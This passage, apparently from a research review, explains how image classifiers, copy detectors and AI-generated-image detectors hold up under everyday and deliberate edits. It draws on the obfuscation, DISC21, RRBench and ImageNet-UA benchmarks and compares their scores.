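They contrast their result with *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021), which found that adversarial training can help against corruptions. An earlier paper, *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019), concluded that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated, but its detailed results suggest how all three findings could be true.

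### Are the two kinds of robustness independent?

Laugros and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell apart birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs of each. They measured robustness to a change $\phi$ as the share of clean accuracy that a network keeps:

$$R^{\phi} = \frac{A_{\phi}}{A_{\text{clean}}} .$$

A network with 80% accuracy on clean images and 60% under blur has a blur score of 0.75. The score does not reflect any reduction in clean-image accuracy caused by a training method.

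Laugros and colleagues wanted a set of common perturbations without near-duplicates, so they first tested which ones overlap. A network trained on defocus blur kept at least 94% of its clean accuracy under zoom, glass and motion blur, but earlier experiments cited by Hendrycks and Dietterich had found that training on one blur did not help with others. Three types of noise overlapped in the same way. Laugros and colleagues therefore kept one noise and one blur, and dropped JPEG compression because it hardly affected the network. The final set has ten perturbations, including obstructions, rotations and shifts in position.

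They then trained four networks adversarially, each with a different attack. The table shows the results for the one trained with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues in smaller steps.

| Perturbation | Standard network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.75 |
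| Brightness change | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Shift in position | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Colour change | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The other three networks had means of 0.84 or 0.85. Laugros and colleagues take these nearly identical means as evidence of independence, but adversarial training helped with noise and blur and hurt elsewhere, and the two effects happened to cancel out in this set of ten.

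Whether adversarial training appears to help therefore depends on the mixture of changes in the test. ImageNet-C has three types of noise and four types of blur among its 15 corruptions. If noise counted three times and blur four times in the average above, the PGD-trained network would score 0.88 and the standard one 0.83. This doesn't predict an ImageNet-C score, because the other perturbations in the average differ from ImageNet-C's. But it shows that the benefit Kireev and colleagues found on common corruptions is compatible with the tie Laugros and colleagues found.

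The losses may also help explain the obfuscation results. The border edit shrinks the picture and reduces its contrast, and perspective composition moves it into part of a larger scene. Adversarial training made the networks of Laugros and colleagues do worse when contrast fell or the picture moved. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two studies differ in their networks, classes and perturbation limits.

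Robustness did not carry over in the opposite direction either. A ResNet-18 trained on all ten common perturbations had a mean score of 0.97 on them, but it kept 2% of its clean accuracy under the one-step attack when the attacker had access to the network, the same as the standard network. A network trained on that attack kept 62%. Stimberg and colleagues likewise report that training on their obfuscations gave no robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

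### Training on the obfuscations themselves

The most direct defence is to train a network on the edits. In the small-batch set-up, half of the training images were ordinary photographs and the other half were divided equally among the obfuscations in use. After training on all 19 obfuscations, ResNet-50 scored between 80.6% and 93.7% on each, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs did not fall.

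The hold-outs remained difficult.

| Network and training | Colour pattern | Low-contrast triangles | Perspective composition | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary photographs only | 10.7% | 11.0% | 29.8% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50, all 19 obfuscations | 36.1% | 22.1% | 34.7% | 5.4% |
| ResNet-200, all 19 obfuscations | 48.4% | 19.5% | 37.9% | 6.6% |

The much deeper ResNet-200 did better on the colour pattern but hardly improved the worst-case score. The 1.2-point difference is about as large as the variation between training runs.

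MixUp, a generic augmentation, was at least as effective on the hold-outs as training on the obfuscations. In the large-batch set-up, ResNet-50 had a worst-case score of 7.4% after training on the 19 obfuscations and 8.7% after training with MixUp and no obfuscated images. The MixUp network was better on every hold-out except the colour pattern. The obfuscation-trained network was far better on the 19 obfuscations it was trained on.

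### Which edits prepare a network for others?

To find out where the limited transfer comes from, the researchers trained ResNet-50 on one obfuscation at a time, together with ordinary photographs. Training on halftone dots and lines helped most with the colour pattern, raising accuracy from 10.7% to 29.1%. Training on shrunken pictures placed on other photographs helped most with perspective composition, but raised accuracy only from 29.8% to 36.3%. For low-contrast triangles, accuracy started at 11.0%, and no single obfuscation raised it above 15.6%.

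Transfer between two edits can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Training on pictures placed on another photograph raised accuracy on pictures placed on a blurred copy of themselves from 37.7% to 70.2%. Training on the blurred backgrounds raised accuracy on the photograph backgrounds only from 34.1% to 43.7%, possibly because a network has to learn to ignore an unrelated background, whereas a blurred copy still contains useful clues. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it shows that similarity between two edits is not enough to predict how much training on one will help with the other.

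The next experiment added the obfuscations to training one by one, starting with those that had helped most across the 19. The worst-case score rose from 1.5% to 2.9% with the first edit and 3.7% with the second. It was 4.7% after nine edits and 4.5% after all 19. Some levelling off was to be expected, because the most useful edits came first. Having fewer training images per edit doesn't seem to be the cause. The share of training images with shifted strips, the first edit added, fell from half to about one in 38, yet accuracy on images with that edit dropped only from 91.5% to 90.4%.

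The final row of this experiment appears to repeat the recipe that produced the 5.4% in the table above, but its score is 4.5%. Differences of about one point between ResNet results in this set-up therefore mean little.

The three official hold-outs are among the hardest edits, so transfer to them may be weaker than usual. The researchers also trained ResNet-50 on 18 of the 19 training obfuscations and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each obfuscation. The table compares the results with those of a network trained without obfuscations and one trained on all 19.

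| Edit tested | Saw no obfuscations | Saw the other 18 | Saw all 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips with inverted colours | 26.8% | 85.6% | 91.6% |
| Shifted strips | 34.1% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Repeated text | 20.1% | 47.0% | 89.3% |
| Border of random pixels | 11.9% | 37.6% | 80.9% |
| Grid of icons | 13.9% | 19.5% | 87.8% |
| Average of all 19 | 31.5% | 56.5% | 87.5% |

On average, a network gained 56 points on an edit when it was trained on all 19 edits, and 25 points when that edit was left out of training. Transfer is therefore much better than it appears from the 5.4%, but it is very uneven. Inverted strips closely resemble some of the other edits, and a network trained on those hardly needs examples of inverted strips. Training on the other 18 edits barely helps with icons, which have no close match among them. Laugros and colleagues found weaker transfer between common perturbations,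 where training on nine of their ten made a network slightly more robust to the tenth.

### The vision transformer

Stimberg and colleagues also trained the vision transformer ViT-B16, and its results don't fit the pattern of the ResNets.

| ViT-B16 training | Colour pattern | Low-contrast triangles | Perspective composition | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 57.5% | 63.7% | 64.6% | 30.7% |
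| All 19 obfuscations | 84.6% | 90.4% | 66.8% | 57.7% |

Training on the obfuscations removed 39% of the transformer's worst-case failures and about 4% of ResNet-50's in the comparable large-batch set-up. Training first on the larger ImageNet-21K added little, bringing the final score to 59.1%.

Training on known obfuscations can help against unknown ones. For this transformer, it helped a great deal with two of the three held-out obfuscations but barely helped with the third, perspective composition, which now limits the result.

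Part of the transformer's advantage may come from its training augmentation, so the experiment doesn't show that its architecture is responsible. The researchers trained ViT-B16 with MixUp, CutMix and RandAugment, and with a different optimiser from ResNet-50's. MixUp alone had more than quadrupled ResNet-50's low score. A ResNet-50 trained with the same augmentations and the 19 obfuscations would make a fairer comparison.

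ViT-B8 still scores higher, at 61.9%, without any obfuscation training. The researchers did not train that model on the obfuscations.

### Algorithms for unfamiliar data

Several training algorithms aim to make networks cope with data that differ from their training data, a problem known as distribution shift. Stimberg and colleagues tried four of them on ResNet-50 with all 19 obfuscations:

- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features from which one classifier can work well in every training condition.
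- DeepCORAL makes the statistics of a network's features similar across conditions.
- Domain-adversarial training (DANN) discourages features that reveal which condition an image came from.
- Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first network and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong.

IRM, DeepCORAL and DANN, but not JTT, were trained using labels that identified the obfuscation in each training image. The worst-case scores were 5.4% for IRM, 5.3% for DeepCORAL, 5.1% for DANN and 4.7% for JTT. None was a significant improvement on ordinary training, which scored 5.4%.

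A likely reason is that these methods can only remove differences between conditions that appear in training. A network could learn to treat all 19 known edits alike and still fail on a new one. All four results are for ResNet-50 in the small-batch set-up, where the scores are so low that a modest benefit would be hard to detect. These results don't rule out a larger effect on a stronger network.

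### From obfuscations to corruptions

Training on the obfuscations also improved results on other tests, but only slightly. ResNet-50 did better on all eight ImageNet variants that Stimberg and colleagues tried, including sketches, artistic renditions, pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. They attribute the largest gain, on ImageNet-C, to its corruptions resembling their obfuscations more than the other variants do.

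Within ImageNet-C, the gains grew with corruption severity and came mainly from the noise corruptions. The researchers suggest that some obfuscations, like noise, force a network to classify images from reduced information. If so, someone who trained on obfuscations could easily overestimate how general an improved ImageNet-C score was, since much of the improvement would come from a few kinds of noise.

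They also suspect that training on noise would not help much against obfuscations, because transfer between edits is often one-sided, but they did not test this. The AugMix result supports this only indirectly, because AugMix doesn't train on ImageNet-C's noise.

### Changing a network versus comparing many networks

These are controlled experiments. When the researchers add MixUp to ResNet-50's training and change nothing else, they can attribute the change in score to MixUp, which a comparison of finished models rarely allows. However, the effect may be specific to the network. The experiments cover three sizes of ResNet and one vision transformer, and the benefit of obfuscation training differs greatly between the two families.

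The experiments also don't show whether models that do well on ImageNet-C tend to do well on obfuscations. Testing this would require both scores for many models. Stimberg and colleagues compare the 38 models' obfuscation scores with their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but not with their ImageNet-C scores.

A generally better model would probably score higher on both corruptions and deliberate edits, so the two scores could rise together even if training for one did nothing for the other. ImageNet-C might therefore be somewhat useful to a platform choosing between finished models. But a developer who tuned one of those models to score higher on ImageNet-C might gain nothing against people who edit images to evade detection.

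## What do tests built from copied and re-shared images add?

People who aren't trying to evade moderation often make the same edits as people who are. They caption a photograph to make a meme, put an emoji on a friend's face, crop a picture, or share a screenshot of it surrounded by an app's buttons and comments. Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues (2022), in *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*, point out that users keep finding new manipulations for harmless reasons, such as new meme formats, and for hostile ones, such as pasting a banned picture onto a harmless background. A moderation system has to cope with both. Unlike the obfuscation benchmark, some tests built from everyday edits include altered images that the system should leave alone.

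### Edits modelled on what users do

*AugLy* (Papakipos and Bitton, 2022) presents a free software library from Meta with over 100 operations that edit images, video, audio or text in ways people do online. Its 34 image operations include crops and rotations, as well as edits that add text or emojis or place the image inside a social network's interface. None of the three established image libraries that Papakipos and Bitton compared it with had overlays of this kind. They don't report how often users make each edit, so AugLy doesn't reflect the proportions in which the edits occur online.

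To demonstrate the library, Papakipos and Bitton tested three ImageNet models: VGG16, ResNet-152 and the newer and stronger EfficientNet-L2. They drew 250 photographs from the validation set and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct label is among the model's five highest-scoring answers. They applied one operation at a time and recorded how far the accuracy fell. Their settings made each edit very noticeable but left the content recognisable. A second sample of 250 photographs from ImageNet V2, a newer test set collected to check for overfitting, gave similar results.

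VGG16 and ResNet-152 lost accuracy under almost every edit. EfficientNet-L2 lost little accuracy under most edits, including overlays, and lost the most under blur and random noise. Papakipos and Bitton attribute this to training. EfficientNet-L2's augmentation included rotations, colour changes and cutout, which blanks out rectangles much as an overlay covers part of a picture. None of the three models had trained on blur or noise. This explanation fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps most with changes that resemble it. However, the models also differ in size and design, and nobody retrained them for this test.

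The user edits that did the most damage to EfficientNet-L2's accuracy were ones that ImageNet-C already covers. The test does not show that overlays are harmless, because it used one setting per operation, and a larger emoji or denser text could have done more damage. With only 250 photographs, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so only the large drops are informative.

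### Same subject or same source?

Platforms can also stop a banned picture without a model that understands what it shows. In copy detection, a platform can keep a fingerprint, or short numerical summary, of an image that a moderator has removed and compare every new upload with the fingerprints on file. Meta AI's *Detecting manipulated images* explains that automatic tools can miss modified copies that other people repost. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) describes Facebook's system, which looked up billions of images each day in a database of hundreds of millions.

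Classification means identifying what an image shows, while copy detection means determining whether two images come from the same source. Images from different sources can show the same thing, and copies of one image can show different things after edits such as cropping.

| Pair of images | Same class? | Copy? |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a dog, and the same photograph with a caption | Yes | Yes |
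| Two photographs of the same dog, taken a second apart | Yes | No |
| A street scene with a dog, and a crop of it that shows only the pavement | No | Yes |

The pavement crop does not preserve the content, so it would be useless to someone who wants to share a picture of the dog, but a copy detector should still match it to the original. Conversely, the detector has to distinguish the two photographs of the dog, even though a classifier should ignore the difference between them. Douze and colleagues first tried three existing methods, and two of them wrongly matched different views of the same object. In the competition that followed, every leading entry scored lower on close-ups of faces than on other pictures, probably because the collection contained many nearly identical frames of the same actors.

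When one picture lies over another, a copy detector only has to match whichever picture is on file, so the image doesn't need a single correct label. The main limitation of copy detection is that it can't recognise a banned picture that no moderator has seen before.

### The Image Similarity dataset

Douze and colleagues built DISC21 for a competition that Meta (then Facebook) launched in June 2021. The dataset has a million reference images, representing pictures already on file, and two sets of 50,000 queries, representing uploads. In each query set, 10,000 images are altered copies of reference images and 40,000 are distractors with no source on file. The distractors are altered too, so a system can't succeed by flagging every image with an added caption. Another million images are for training.

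For every suspected copy, an entrant submits the query, its supposed source and a confidence score. The organisers merge the pairs for all queries into one list, sort it by confidence and compute the micro average precision:

$$\mu AP = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\,\Delta r(i).$$

Here $p(i)$ is the precision of the first $i$ pairs (the share that are correct), and $\Delta r(i)$ is the increase in recall (the share of all copies found) from adding pair $i$. An invented example has three copies and two distractors.

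| Rank | Query | Confidence | Correct match? | Precision so far | Rise in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy A | 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Distractor | 0.90 | No | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | Copy B | 0.80 | Yes | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Distractor | 0.60 | No | 2/4 | 0 |
| 5 | Copy C | 0.50 | Yes | 3/5 | 1/3 |

The score is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3, or 75.6%. The system found the right source for every copy, so it would score 100% on a measure based only on how it ranked the candidates for each copy. It loses almost a quarter of the score here because it assigned higher confidence to a distractor than to two real copies. A platform that blocks uploads above a confidence threshold would have the same problem, since any threshold low enough to catch copy C would also block both distractors.

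False matches become much more common as the reference set grows. Douze and colleagues give the example of a system that finds 6,000 of the 10,000 copies and reports 1,500 false matches, a precision of 80%. If the reference set grew from one million to ten million images without adding any true matches, the same threshold would give about 15,000 false matches, and precision would fall to 29%. Large platforms therefore act only on very confident matches and accept missing many copies.

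### How hard the organisers made it

Douze and colleagues tracked the scores of existing methods while making the queries, and adjusted the difficulty until the scores were between 10% and 40%. The table shows the results on the first query set.

| Baseline | μAP | μAP with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| GIST (simple summary of edge directions, reduced to 256 numbers) | 15.6% | Not reported |
| Multigrain (one neural-network summary of the whole image) | 16.5% | 36.4% |
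| HOW with ASMK (many summaries of image parts) | 17.3% | 37.2% |

Normalisation makes confidence scores comparable between queries. Some pictures, such as a plain sky, resemble a great many others, so a high similarity means little. The correction subtracts a multiple of the query's similarity to a training image that is known not to match:

$$\hat{s}(q,r) = s(q,r) - \beta\, s(q,t_n),$$

where $q$ is the query, $r$ the reference image, $t_n$ the $n$-th most similar training image and $\beta$ a fixed weight. This step alone more than doubled two of the scores, without making the networks any better at seeing through an edit.

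Douze and colleagues based the mixture of edits roughly on what Facebook encountered but deliberately made it harder, so that the benchmark would stay useful for years. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often a platform misses copies. The benchmark still proved too easy within months, as the best entries passed 90% on the first query set, so the organisers made the edits in the final set stronger and added new ones.

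Unlike Stimberg and colleagues, Douze and colleagues did not check by hand whether the automatic edits left the picture recognisable. They accept that the source may have disappeared completely from some queries.

### Eleven human editors

Programs from AugLy made 5,960 of the 10,000 altered copies in the final set, and 11 editors made the other 4,040. The editors worked in GIMP, a free photo editor. They were told to use two to five tools on each image, vary the tools as much as possible, spend about three minutes per image once they had some practice, and make sure they could still recognise the source. For the final set, they also photographed some pictures from a print or a screen, which is hard to imitate in software.

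The organisers asked the editors to make the copies very difficult to match, but the manual edits were generally easier to match than the automatic ones. Schlauch reports in *Meet the winners of the Image Similarity Challenge* that the prize-winning teams had trained on heavy augmentation, in many cases with AugLy itself. That training should have made the automatic edits easier to match, so the result is even more surprising.

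The most likely reason is how the organisers made the automatic edits. They calibrated the program's random choices against existing methods and favoured long sequences of operations, so 2,340 images went through four steps and only 132 through one. The program also did not check its results, whereas human editors had to keep the source recognisable. The editors had no detector to test their edits on, so they couldn't learn which ones succeeded. Papakipos and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

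A comparison of the 11 editors found large differences between them. One made significantly harder copies than another, who had not used strong geometric overlays. With so few editors, replacing a few of them could have changed the average considerably.

The result is a good reason not to assume that human edits are harder for a machine than automated ones. A program's random edits can be harsher than those of a person who has three minutes and wants the picture to stay recognisable. Evaders' edits may still be hard, because an advertiser can keep the versions that get through and drop the rest, whereas these editors got no such feedback. The dataset can't simulate that selection because it contains only one altered copy of each source, and measuring worst-case accuracy requires several edits of the same picture.

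### Crops, insertions and long sequences

Severe crops and insertion into an unrelated picture were the hardest automatic edits, especially when combined with noise, blur or similar changes. Perspective composition, the obfuscation that limited the best vision transformers, also places the picture inside another scene, which suggests that models have the same weakness on two different tasks. The winning system in the open track still found the source of about half of the crops that kept only 6–12% of the original picture. It found the source about 80% of the time when the copied picture covered less than a fifth of the query.

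Papakipos and colleagues also grouped the queries by number of operations. Each additional operation lowered the score by more than the previous one had, and the gap between the best and worst of the leading entries grew from less than 5 points to more than 20. This is the best evidence so far that tests of single edits understate the effect of combinations. However, every image with five operations included a perturbation computed to mislead a neural network, so the number of operations was not the only difference.

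Those computed perturbations were fairly harmless overall. The organisers had no access to the entrants' systems, so they targeted seven other networks instead. They found that a perturbation worked well only against the network it was computed for.

To estimate how much each of the 31 operations contributed, Papakipos and colleagues gave each a fixed penalty $P_t$ and modelled the score of a query with $N$ operations as

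$$AP = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} P_{t_i}.$$

If a crop had a penalty of 0.3 and a caption 0.1, the model would predict a score of 0.6 for an image with both. The paper describes the model as very rough. This is because the penalties don't simply add up, as the paper's finding about long sequences shows. The model is good enough to identify the hardest operations, but not to predict the score for an untested combination.

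### Scores in 2021 and since

More than 200 participants submitted entries. VisionForce won the matching track, which allowed any method, with a score of 83.3%. Shuhei Yokoo won the descriptor track, which allowed only 256 numbers per image, with 63.5%. A team from the identity-verification company ZOLOZ scored 74.2% in the descriptor track but could not win a prize because it didn't release its code.

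VisionForce, which had the best matching score, combined 33 neural networks and compared many parts of each picture. This took around 900 gigabytes of memory for the reference images, compared with about one gigabyte for a system in the descriptor track. A platform with hundreds of millions of pictures on file would have to use a system that needs much less memory and computation.

Lu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*, trained a network using a record of where each pixel ends up after an image is edited. On the final query set, they report 85.6% for matching and 65.8% for descriptors. Both scores are about two points higher than the prize winners', but the descriptor score is still well below ZOLOZ's. The method improves efficiency more than accuracy. On the easier queries of the first phase, a small vision transformer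 applied to several crops scored 88.7%, about the same as VisionForce's 33 networks (88.6%).

They also report how many copies each system finds when 90% of its reported matches are correct, which is closer to what a platform needs to know. On the final set, their matching system found 80.0% of the copies and VisionForce found 73.1%. The 2021 runner-up found 79.2%, more than VisionForce despite a slightly lower μAP, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the measure.

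Pictures that resemble the references but are not copies remain difficult. With such pictures added to the dataset, Lu and colleagues found only 36.8% of the copies at the same 90% precision. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, October 2026) reports a similar problem in a benchmark that tests whether fingerprints can reunite a picture with a lost record of its origin. The best copy detectors found up to 75.5% of the altered images at a threshold that allowed one false match per ten million comparisons, and similar pictures in a product catalogue caused most of the false matches.

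Even at a false-match rate of one in ten million comparisons, a service that compares each upload with 100,000 pictures would get about one false match per 100 uploads. With ten million pictures, it would get about one per upload.

### Is the picture AI-generated?

A third task is to decide whether an image came from a camera or an AI image generator. RRBench, presented at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025, tests how well this works after an image has circulated. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues collected 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images of everyday life and of subjects such as war, disasters and politics. They sent each image two to six times through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Facebook and X, which compress or shrink pictures. They also re-digitised images by scanning or photographing a printout, or by photographing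 a screen or a projection.

The tests covered 17 specialised detectors and ten vision-language models. The detectors had trained on a sample of similar images, while the vision-language models received only a written instruction. For some of these systems, the table gives the percentage of generated images they identified. The last column gives their accuracy over real and generated images in all three conditions, where guessing would score 50%.

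| Model | Original | After sharing | Re-digitised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5 | 92.8 | 64.3 | 89.6 |
| AIDE | 79.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 78.4 |
| DIRE | 89.7 | 90.3 | 1.4 | 79.4 |
| SAFE | 98.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 79.4 | 69.2 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.1 | 71.3 | 62.3 | 82.5 |

SAFE had the best result on original generated images but missed nearly all of them after a few rounds of sharing. Its accuracy on real photographs rose at the same time, from 88.2% to 98.9%, because it labelled nearly every image real. If someone had shared the generated images to evade detection, the attack success rate would have been at least 99% without any editing. DIRE withstood sharing but failed after re-digitisation. Good performance under one everyday change is therefore weak evidence of good performance under another, as with the obfuscations.

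Sharing harms these detectors so much because it can destroy the evidence of how a picture was made while preserving what it shows. Many detectors rely on faint regularities in texture or noise, which compression removes. AIDE's performance changed little, and Li, Wang and colleagues suggest this is because it also uses features related to the picture's meaning. The effect of an edit therefore depends on the task. A few rounds of compression that make SAFE fail completely would hardly affect a filter for pictures of dogs.

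The vision-language models' accuracy fell less sharply than that of the worst detectors, but GPT-4o still missed about 31% of the re-digitised generated images. It also mistook more real photographs for generated ones, as its accuracy on them fell from 92.7% to 76.9%. When the researchers told it to ignore traces of sharing and re-digitisation and focus on the content, its accuracy on re-digitised images rose from 73.1% to 78.6%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't show how late-2026 models would perform.

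### How people compared

In the same study, 192 people judged images on a 4K screen with no time limit. One group saw everyday scenes and the other saw the high-stakes subjects. Both groups then looked at a few examples and took the test again. The table shows the percentage of generated images they identified, with their overall accuracy in the last column.

| Group and stage | Original | After sharing | Re-digitised | Overall accuracy |
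|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, before examples | 64.9 | 46.9 | 42.0 | 65.1 |
| Everyday scenes, after examples | 66.4 | 66.3 | 63.2 | 73.3 |
| High-stakes scenes, before examples | 46.2 | 23.3 | 29.2 | 54.5 |
| High-stakes scenes, after examples | 58.6 | 42.2 | 38.4 | 64.5 |

People did worse than the best models even after seeing the examples, although they judged far fewer images. The high-stakes group began barely above chance. Li, Wang and colleagues emphasise how quickly people improved, and the gain on shared and re-digitised images was large. But they describe no group that took the test twice without seeing examples, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

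People can judge whether a dog is still visible under an overlay, but they are poor at judging whether a picture is AI-generated. For that task, as for copy detection, a benchmark has to take its correct answers from records of where the images came from.

*GlobalForge* (2026) introduces RealDeg-Bench, another test of detectors under common sharing operations, along with a detector that relies on a picture's overall structure and less on fragile local traces. A widely shared picture exists online in many versions, some much less degraded than others. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) collects such near-duplicates of real and generated images so that a detector can give more weight to the versions with the best evidence. Doing this on a platform would first require finding the other versions, which is a copy-detection problem.

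## What changes when the attacker adapts the edit to the model?

A static benchmark can make a filter look safer than it is, because a real uploader may be able to see whether an edit worked and try again. Suppose a filter catches 90% of pictures with a random pattern of shapes over them. If every new pattern had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an uploader would have better than even odds after seven tries. In practice the chances aren't independent, since some pictures are easier to recognise than others, but several tries still give better odds than one. An uploader with access to the filter's internals can also calculate which pattern will work.

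To test a model against an attacker who adapts the edit to it, a benchmark needs a way of editing images, a limit on how strong the edits can be, and a procedure for finding edits that fool the model, which the tester runs separately on each model. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of this kind, ImageNet-UA, for visible distortions. A much larger revision of the paper followed in 2023.

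### From random fog to optimised fog

ImageNet-C's fog program draws a cloudy texture with the diamond-square algorithm. The algorithm starts from a few points on a grid, fills in the points between them with the average of their neighbours plus a random offset, and repeats this at finer scales. The program doesn't use the classifier, so the thick patches may cover the object being classified or the background by chance.

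ImageNet-UA lets the attacker choose those numbers. Kaufmann and colleagues rewrote the program to be differentiable, which means that an attacker with the model's internals can calculate how a small change to any setting would affect the model's error. Let $A(x,\delta)$ be the picture that results from applying distortion $A$ to photograph $x$ with settings $\delta$. The attacker may produce any picture in the set

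$$S_x^{A,\varepsilon} = \{A(x,\delta) : \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

and looks for the settings that do the most damage:

$$\delta^{*} = \underset{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; J\big(\theta, A(x,\delta), y\big).$$

$J$ is again the training loss. The search uses projected gradient descent, but each step changes the fog's settings rather than individual pixel values. The norm limits only those settings, so the change to the image can be large and plainly visible.

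The 2023 version has 19 distortions, 18 of them new. Eight make up the main test, and developers may use the other eleven, which include fog, to tune their defences.

| Attack | What the search adjusts |
|---|---|
| Snow | The intensity of individual snowflakes |
| Pixel | How strongly each block of the picture is pixelated |
| JPEG | The numbers that encode the compressed picture |
| Elastic | How far, and in which direction, each part of the picture stretches |
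| Wood | Concentric rings that resemble wood grain |
| Glitch | Sideways shifts of the colour channels in horizontal bars |
| Kaleidoscope | The colours and borders of polygons laid over the picture |
| Gabor | A noise pattern that covers parts of the picture |

Defenders are not allowed to train on these eight attacks, and they must let the attacker compute gradients. At the published settings, the eight attacks take 740 gradient steps per photograph, and the tester has to repeat them for every model. The obfuscation benchmark of Stimberg and colleagues needs only three predictions per photograph.

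### Setting the strengths and computing the score

A limit of 0.5 on the fog settings and a limit of 15 on the snow settings have no common scale. In the 2019 version, the researchers therefore trained networks against each distortion at each strength and recorded the accuracy these networks reached. This "adversarial training accuracy", or ATA, is an estimate of how well a defender could do who knew exactly which attack was coming. They then chose six strengths per attack, with similar ATA values across attacks at the weaker strengths. At the weakest, for example, ATA was between 84.0% and 85.9% for all eight attacks in that version. A model's score against attack $A$ was its total accuracy as a percentage of the total ATA:

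$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)} .$$

The test used 100 of ImageNet's classes. For fog, the six ATA values were 85.8, 83.8, 79.0, 68.4, 67.9 and 64.7%, an average of 74.9%, so most of the fogged pictures still held enough information for a network trained on such fog to classify them correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 was right on 94.2% of the clean photographs but scored 15.8 for fog, which works out at an average accuracy of about 12% under optimised fog.

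The revision replaced this with a simpler score. Each attack has a low, a medium and a high strength, and the headline figure, unforeseen adversarial accuracy or UA2, is the plain average of a model's accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f).$$

UA2 averages a model's accuracy over eight distortions, each applied with the most damaging settings a search can find. It therefore measures accuracy against an attacker who must pick one of the eight at random. As with the obfuscations, the model's worst-case accuracy is at most the lowest of the eight accuracies.

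### Can people still name the object?

Kaufmann and colleagues paid people to label the attacked pictures, with four raters per picture and a majority vote. The raters were right on 95.4% of clean pictures and about 91% of attacked ones. The exception was the Glitch attack, where they were right on 80.2% of pictures and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous.

This is better evidence that the edits preserve content than Stimberg and colleagues have for their obfuscations, which they checked themselves on 50 pictures per edit. The test was still lenient, because the raters chose from a list and were told that one of the labels was present, so they could sometimes succeed by elimination. The models had to choose among 1,000 classes, so comparing the two sets of scores directly is unfair to the models.

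### How the defences did

The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy under whichever of the eight attacks hurt it most. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Clean | Norm-bounded attack (4/255) | UA2 | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, $p=\infty$, limit 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
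| ResNet-50, adversarial training, $p=2$, limit 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, adversarial training, $p=\infty$, limit 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| ViT-base, adversarial training, $p=\infty$, limit 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

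Adversarial training against norm-bounded perturbations helped ResNet-50 against visible attacks but lowered its clean accuracy by about 20 points. Limiting the straight-line norm ($p=2$) worked better than the more popular limit on the largest single change ($p=\infty$), even when clean accuracy was similar. With a smaller limit of 3, the $p=2$ network had a clean accuracy of 62.8% and a UA2 of 12.2%, while a $p=\infty$ network with 63.9% clean accuracy had a UA2 of 7.9%.

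The benefit varied widely between attacks. Training with $p=2$ raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 39.7% under the JPEG attack, but only from 0% to 0.3% under kaleidoscope. The JPEG attack makes many small changes across the image, much as a norm-bounded perturbation does, while kaleidoscope adds large polygons. In the 2019 experiments, training with $p=2$ also substantially improved results against most attacks, but not against fog.

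Those earlier experiments also showed how a norm-based test can mislead. As the researchers raised the training limit for $p=\infty$ from 8/255 upwards, the networks kept improving against $p=\infty$ attacks but got worse against the others, so a developer who measured only $p=\infty$ attacks would have seen steady progress.

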